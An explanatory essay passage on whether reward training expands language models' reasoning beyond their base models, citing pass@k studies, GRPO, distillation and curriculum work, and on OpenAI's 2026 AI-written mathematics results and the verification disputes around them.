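They also followed one model through its training. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same for programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. However, most of the programming comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training.

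The base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved in a set of competition questions. Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, what probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These were typical of the base model's own output. They concluded that the rewards had made existing ways of reasoning more frequent without creating new ones.

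The trained models' answers were less varied, which might explain why extra attempts helped them less. Raising their temperature until their output was as varied as the base model's helped only slightly, and they still fell short of the base model. The choice of training algorithm mattered little. With each of six common algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

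Distillation, another kind of post-training, did extend what a model could solve. It trains one model on text written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better than its base version however many attempts the two were given. Distillation uses the same cross-entropy loss as base training, so in this comparison learning to predict better text added more than rewards did. But DeepSeek-R1 had undergone reward training, so the better text didn't come from prediction alone.

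The models were small by the standards of 2026, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reward training would change the result. Giving the model 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped a little. They thought better exploration, or training in which a model acts in an environment over many turns, might produce abilities the base model lacks.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in Qwen3-14B, a newer model. Reward training raised its score with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30. If the test had 30 problems, the drop would be a single problem, too little to support the paper's claim that reward training doesn't expand what a model can do.

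### When every attempt fails

The way common algorithms use rewards helps explain why hard problems can stay out of reach. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem and gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a score of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, this happens more than 99% of the time.

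Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a teacher. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems just within or just beyond a model's reach. In each round they picked 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions and then applied ordinary reward training. After three rounds, the share of problems that five models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reward training without the teacher lowered that share by half a point.

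This is good evidence that the limit isn't fixed, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can move it. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods, as in distillation. But those solutions covered only about 60 problems, so the rewards probably helped the model apply the methods more widely. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer and carefully controlled reward training extended what models could solve.

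*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that reward training produces real gains that the total score at 256 attempts does not show. A fair number of the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary reward training, both on a separate test and on problems similar to the training ones. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time, and these losses increasingly cancelled out the gains as training went on. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining on problems the model could already solve.

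Some of this movement would happen without any learning. If a model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it if the test is repeated. In the same paper, training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised the total score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to attribute to chance. A model can learn from such problems because, even if all eight attempts at a problem usually fail, one may succeed in a later round.

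### Old steps in a new chain

The two sides may be describing the same change. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training improves a model's basic skills on problems it can solve, and that the model can then combine these skills into long solutions it couldn't produce before.

Consider a solution with 30 steps, each of which the base model gets right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole solution is

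$$0.7^{30}\approx 0.00002$$

or about one in 44,000, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If reward training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the chance of completing the solution rises to 21%, and 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Every step was familiar to the base model, yet the trained model solves a problem that the base model practically never could.

Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. A test with 256 attempts is a useful practical standard, but failing it doesn't show that the base model had no chance of producing a correct solution.

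*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives enough probability to good answers. It also cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from base training, but says it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new skills.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the dispute as unresolved. It reports that reward training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. It also warns that contamination complicates the evidence, since a base model may solve a test problem from memory if the problem appeared in its training text. The experimental results are more consistent than the slogans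 on either side. Ordinary reward training on small models mostly draws out abilities learned through prediction, sometimes adds solutions the base model would hardly ever find, and can make other solutions harder to reach.

### Mathematics that nobody had written down

These experiments use problems with known answers. Open problems in mathematics test more directly whether a system can go beyond its training text, because that text can't contain a solution nobody has found.

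In July 2025, OpenAI said an experimental model had solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Those problems were new, but the people who wrote them knew the answers. In May 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself, said he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported ten more results on long-standing problems.

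On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. The claimed results include a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis.

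Experts found errors almost at once. The first three withdrawals came a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) attributes them to a wrong sign in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The independent group of mathematicians that advised the company on the release has not endorsed the results.

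About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so most still depend on human readers to check them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. The proofs are slow to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

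### What a computer check covers

A successful Lean check makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it applies only to the statement that someone wrote in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean version with the paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

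The same gap appeared in a November claim about matrix multiplication. OpenAI's manuscript states that the steps needed to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices grow as $n^{2.25}$ and that no method can do better. The Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean proof of this limit covers only methods without division, while the manuscript also allows division.

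Some of the later claims have had more scrutiny. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, though no one had yet documented a full review by mathematicians.

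In October, OpenAI also claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are among those reviewing the result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that the reviewers said taking part didn't mean they had certified it. Outsiders can't yet assess another claim from the same day, about the equations behind particle physics, because OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of physicists.

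A computer check also can't show where an idea came from. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, the proof would be a weaker example of a system going beyond what people had worked out.

### How much of this prediction did

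If the writers' level were a ceiling, no system built on a language model could prove something the writers had been unable to prove. A single counterexample would refute this, so the 372 families of results need not all be correct. The Erdős disproof is a strong candidate, since mathematicians have had since May to examine it and OpenAI says that others have already built on it. The proofs that passed independent checking programs are also candidates. The ceiling could hold only if every one of these results is wrong or was already in the training text, which is very implausible.

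This conclusion applies to systems that began as predictors and then went through much more training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model relied on recent advances in reinforcement learning and used a lot of computing power while working on the problems. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the 722 manuscripts, but it presumably had similar training. If most of its ability came from rewards for correct proofs, its results support Sutton's case for learning from experience at least as much as the case for prediction.

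A model that computes for hours per result can also write out its reasoning, so the proofs provide little evidence about how much inference the network does in a single forward pass.

The success rate is uncertain too. The 372 families from about 4,000 problems would be roughly one family for every eleven problems, but OpenAI didn't publish the problems the model failed to solve. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised that nobody at the company was likely to have thought of them. OpenAI said a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's view that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

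To measure what prediction contributed, researchers would have to give the model's base version the same problems, with the same amount of computation and a program to check its proofs. They could then repeat the test after each stage of post-training. The results might not settle the matter, because a base model could fail every problem and still have most of the skills that the finished system combines. But the test would show how far those skills go without rewards, and at present only OpenAI could run it.
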